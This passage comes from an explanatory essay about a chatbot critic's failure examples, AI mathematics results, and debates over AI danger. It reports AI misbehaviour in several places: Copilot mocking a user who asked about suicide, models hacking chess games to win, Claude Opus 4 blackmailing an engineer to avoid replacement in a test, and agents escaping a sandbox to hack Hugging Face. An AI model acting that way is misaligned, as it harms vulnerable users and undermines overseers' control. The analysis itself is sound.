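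Real mistakes are not independent. One out-of-date web page could put several wrong names in one line-up and none in the others, so the same number of wrong names would affect fewer teams. The formula also ignores a tool's ability to check its work. Still, better models have not eliminated the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability had risen less than their accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. At that rate it would get 30 questions in a row right about 7% of the time, though last night's line-ups should be easier to find.

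Whether such a report is useless depends on how much work it takes to check. With 21 of the 30 teams wrong and no indication of which ones, Fraser would have had to look up every team himself. If only one or two had been wrong, the report might have saved him some time, provided that a mistake about basketball did no harm.

### Are the screenshots fair?

People often accuse Fraser of faking his examples. He says he didn't, and that anyone can try the same prompts. That was a good answer at the time, but companies replace their models, so a reader today can't repeat a test from early 2025 on the same system.

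Others post screenshots in which the chatbot gets the answer right. Fraser replies by asking, if the same question sometimes gets a right answer and sometimes a wrong one, and the user can't tell in advance which, "how useful is this tool?" This is hard to answer as an argument about reliability, and the critics' screenshots support it.

Fraser's screenshots don't show how often a model fails. Someone who tries a question 20 times on a model that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure, and one is enough for a post. Fraser doesn't say how many attempts each screenshot took. The Princeton riddle study avoided this problem by asking every question ten times and counting all the answers.

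Enthusiasts also report results selectively. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They write that without the number of attempts, the announced solutions are a numerator without a denominator. A screenshot of a failure also leaves out the number of attempts.

The remaining objection is that hardly anyone needs a chatbot to add 40-digit numbers. Riley answered it with a comparison from the neuroscientist Paul Cisek. Newton's physics works almost everywhere, but the few cases where Einstein's theory predicts better were enough to defeat it as the ultimate explanation. In the same way, consistent failure at odd tasks could show that models are not intelligent in the way people are. This is a fair point about the kind of intelligence models have, but engineers still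 use Newton's physics, and we likewise learn little from an odd failure about how well a model does its ordinary work.

### Unreliable, different or not reasoning at all

People use examples like Fraser's to support three claims, which are that models are unreliable, that they reason differently from people, and that they don't reason. The basketball report and the decimals are good evidence of unreliability, at least for the models of 2025. The sums that went better at multiples of three digits, and Claude's two paths to 95, are good evidence that models work differently from people. Fraser doesn't make the third claim in the interview, where he says he doesn't know what role the written reasoning plays.

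In people, the skills come in a fixed order, and someone who can't add reliably won't prove theorems. Bie and colleagues point out that models don't follow this order, so we can infer little about a model's ability on hard tasks from its failure at an easy one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

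New theorems are stronger evidence than test scores, because nobody has written a proof for the model to recall. Mathematicians had known for years that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026; this is Lucca Fraser, not Colin) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in these papers could do all sorts of new things with them. The results he mentions include a faster algorithm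 for the Fourier transform, although the gain is far too small to matter in practice.

It's hard to see what "they don't reason" could mean after this. One could reserve the word for conscious thought or for whatever people do, but the first meaning has little to do with sums or riddles, and the second turns the statement into the claim that models differ from people. Fraser hoped that a model would find a symbolic representation of two plus two and work with that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra did something similar in a test built from unfamiliar environments, writing down their mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for them. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps, and 62.7% with software that preserved only the notes it chose to keep.

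AI systems also fail at most of the open mathematics problems they are given. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, and by 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Deep Research had a higher success rate on basketball, getting nine of 30 teams right. But Lean can reject a bad proof with little effort, and a correct proof settles its question permanently, while Fraser had to check the line-ups himself.

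## The Copilot incident and arguments about AI danger

Fraser received press attention in February 2024 for a conversation with Copilot about suicide. He complained that the chatbot was unsafe, a more serious fault than giving a harmless wrong answer about a game show.

### The conversation with Copilot

Fraser began by asking Copilot not to use emojis, which he said gave him panic attacks. When he asked whether he should end his life, Copilot told him not to and said he had a lot to live for. It took this back in the same reply and added that he couldn't tell whether it was being honest. He posted the exchange on X.

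Microsoft blamed "a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted" to get past its safety systems, and said people who used Copilot as intended would not see such replies. Fraser told Davalos and Bass that "there wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he had done.

The full conversation has evidence for both sides, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*. In one message, Fraser asked more than two dozen questions on various subjects, apparently to confuse the chatbot. Another message implied that Copilot had already called itself the Joker, the Batman villain, although Fraser had never asked about him. But Copilot misbehaved from the start. It promised to stop using emojis but used them in all six replies, and it claimed to find his phobia funny.

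Davalos and Bass also describe a Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot kept using them and wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Fraser and the Reddit user are unlikely to have thought of such an odd request separately, so a prompt known to provoke Copilot was probably circulating. This gives some support to Microsoft's account of how Fraser's conversation began. Still, a request to leave out emojis is hardly an attack on a safety system, and someone in real distress could make an odd request and then ask what Fraser asked. Copilot could not tell a tester from a person in danger, and should have given both the same reply.

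Gizmodo notes that chatbots often have trouble with instructions not to do something, which could explain the emojis but not why such a mild request led to cruelty. Fraser's view of ChatGPT as a fictional character suggests a possible explanation. After Copilot promised to stop and then carried on, the conversation read like one between a vulnerable man and somebody tormenting him, and a likely continuation of such a text is more torment. This is a guess, but it fits Copilot's later messages, which implied that it often lied and had a hidden agenda.

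Microsoft said it had strengthened its safety filters and was helping the system detect and block prompts of this type. In its current description of Copilot, Microsoft explains that several classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check the prompt and the conversation history for harmful content before a model answers. Checking the history is useful because a conversation can become harmful over several messages that each look harmless. But these filters don't change what the model would write if a similar conversation got past them.

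Quartz reports that in February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, a tool that helps security specialists find risks in generative AI, and that in March it extended its testing tools for business customers to cover safety. There is no sign that either step was a response to Fraser.

### What Fraser has said about danger

In his post about Copilot, Fraser called it "incredibly reckless and irresponsible" of Microsoft to make the chatbot available to everyone. He was criticising the company for releasing a product it couldn't control, and the criticism doesn't depend on whether Copilot meant any harm.

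Neither the press reports on Copilot nor the 2025 interview contains a statement by Fraser about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He also doesn't predict in them whether or when anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. He may have discussed both on X, where he posts often, but no dated statement has turned up. Some remarks in the interview that sound like a position on these subjects are Riley's, including the remark that he didn't want to convince people that "we're on a path to digital sentience".

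Fraser told Ben Riley that education was "the most intractable real-world problem" the technology had presented. He thinks people exaggerate in both directions. When they discussed a magazine story about cheating that opened with a man building an app for it, Fraser pointed out that such a man would of course say that everybody cheats. When Riley mentioned OpenAI's figure that a third of college students use ChatGPT, Fraser replied that we don't know what they use it for. He said some may be asking about something they found confusing, which would be great if the answers were right.

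But students can copy from ChatGPT easily and for free, and teachers can't prove it even when they strongly suspect it. Some people suggest going back to handwritten exams. Fraser objects that teachers would then have to reorganise the whole way they test students, and he considers this burden the biggest part of the crisis.

Schools have this problem because chatbots write passable essays. If chatbots failed at essays as badly as some of them fail at altered riddles, teachers would catch more of the students who copy from them. So the problem Fraser considers hardest to solve is likely to get worse as the models improve. He doesn't treat the models' failures as evidence that they are harmless.

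### Can a system that fails easy puzzles take over?

Some of Fraser's readers find his examples reassuring. They reason that if a program tells a player to give up a car she can see, it is not about to take over the world. Fraser doesn't make this argument in the interview.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic, posted a warning of AI catastrophe on X. Fortune (2026) reported that it spread further than earlier warnings and that the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously. The magazine attributed the post's reach partly to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them (a sandbox) and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

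The reassuring argument is strongest when it addresses the assumptions behind such warnings. Carlini's *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* places opinions about AI on a spectrum, from people who want to speed it up whatever the consequences to people who expect doom. The second group thinks future systems will become superhuman at enough tasks to gain control. Those tasks would presumably include making long plans, outmanoeuvring people who resist and noticing when the situation has changed. Models that fail altered riddles are bad at noticing such changes. A model that gives the usual answer when the doors are transparent might also stick to its usual plan after its opponents change the passwords.

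The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat* made a related case in July 2023. It described as science fiction the paper clip scenario, in which a machine told to make paper clips pursues that goal at everyone's expense. It argued that existing AI carried out specific tasks and could not make the layered judgements that such a plan requires. It also argued that AI did not have independent access to enough critical infrastructure to do that kind of damage.

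Noticing and retrying failed steps can greatly improve a long plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each works with probability 0.95, and one failure ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the system always notices a failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step works with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the whole plan with probability 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 78%.

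A model that defends its mistake when the user points it out, as Fraser's did with the transparent doors, is in the first position. Opponents who notice a failed attempt could also prevent a second one. But reasoning models already correct some of their own mistakes on altered riddles, so this part of the argument weakens as the models improve.

The argument is also partly about timing. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that AGI won't exist by that date and won't be close. It points to tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, and to mistakes in everyday use, such as failing to see that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024. It also describes progress as slow and incremental. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series the post relies on, has weakened that evidence considerably. Even a correct forecast would mean only that the danger is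 further away.

### Uneven ability

Fraser himself says that progress in one area need not carry over to another, and models that make arithmetic mistakes have produced new theorems. Both points count against the reassuring argument.

Sceptics of AI mathematics concede part of this. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis calls the results so far "conceptually stale" because the models assemble known pieces using known approaches. He applies this criticism to the result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but grants that the work was laborious and hard to get right, and that no human had done it despite a million-dollar prize.

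If Ruthenis is right, there is some reason to doubt that current methods will produce a superhuman researcher. This is less reassuring for computer security, because breaking into a system often takes patience and known techniques more than new ideas. An intruder can also tell when a break-in has worked, much as a program can check a proof, and can keep trying after many failures. An agent with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody stops it.

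A chess experiment shows how a system can be weak at a task and still cause trouble. In the forum thread *open AI wins again Stockfish*, smatovic quotes MIT Technology Review's account of it. Palisade Research had seven language models play hundreds of games against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack 45 of its 122 games and "won" seven times, while DeepSeek's R1 tried to cheat in 11 of its 74. Their methods included trying to access a file belonging to the chess program.

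R1 and the full version of o1 often failed the trivial puzzles in the Google DeepMind study, so models with that weakness can still look for a way around the rules. They may have done so because they were outmatched at chess and had little hope of winning properly. Whether "hack" is the right word depends on what the models were allowed to do, because a model told to win might treat changing a file as acceptable. Most of o1-preview's attempts to get around the rules failed.

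Uneven ability doesn't make the models dangerous either. A system can prove theorems and still be unable to run a long campaign against people trying to stop it. Judging that risk requires testing the abilities such a campaign would need, which neither the riddles nor the theorems do directly.

### Fictional characters with tools

Copilot wrote to Fraser that it could hack into his devices. In February 2024 it almost certainly had no means of doing so, and someone who thinks of the chatbot as a fictional character could dismiss the threat as a villain's line. Such threats become harder to dismiss when a company connects the model to other software, because if the model can send email, a real person may receive a threat written by the character it is playing.

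Anthropic tested something close to this in an invented scenario. As Willison (2025) describes it, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic then tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models.

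The scenario reads like the beginning of a thriller, and the models may well have simply continued the story in the obvious way. That possibility is a good reason not to conclude that Claude wanted to survive, and not to treat the results as an estimate of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. But real inboxes also contain affairs and plans to replace software, and a model that continues the story there could do real damage.

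Ali Afroz, a reader quoted in The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*, makes the general point that if an AI behaves like a superintelligent agent, it doesn't matter whether it has goals of its own. Afroz adds that if current methods can produce an imitation of a very smart person, we can't assume they will never produce an imitation of someone smarter. This claim is less secure, because people's writing contains no examples of superhuman thought, and Afroz accepts that the available data imposes limits. Training on tasks with checkable answers gets around some of those limits, because it rewards success even on tasks no person has ever managed.

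The fictional-character view makes predictions of a takeover harder to defend. A character that changes with the text may abandon its aim as easily as it adopted it, and a long plan requires a more consistent aim. Shorter episodes require less consistency. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face, which Fortune noted would be a crime if a person had done it. The incident weakens the assumption that AI systems will have only the access people choose to give them, although Hugging Face is a website for developers and not critical infrastructure.

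### Unreliability as a hazard

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence but still wants someone to intervene in how AI companies work. He describes the harms as side effects of reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence. He thinks the companies could avoid these harms by concentrating on useful products and following common-sense safety rules in their research, but that they are too committed to their goal to do so. This resembles Fraser's complaint about Microsoft, although Fraser was criticising a product release rather than research.

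AI systems can also cause trouble without a hostile aim. Willison (2026) describes signs of AI agents on the sites of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The agents had edited practice pages, tried to use a shared text editor to fetch content from elsewhere and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a database. Willison's best guess is that most were training for research tasks.

Fraser's examples are relevant to accidents like this because a model that can misread a simple riddle can also misread an instruction. A user can ignore a wrong answer on a screen, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone has checked it. Such an accident is far less serious than human extinction, and the damage depends largely on what the agent controls. Fraser's examples therefore give companies a reason to limit what their agents can do without a person's approval.
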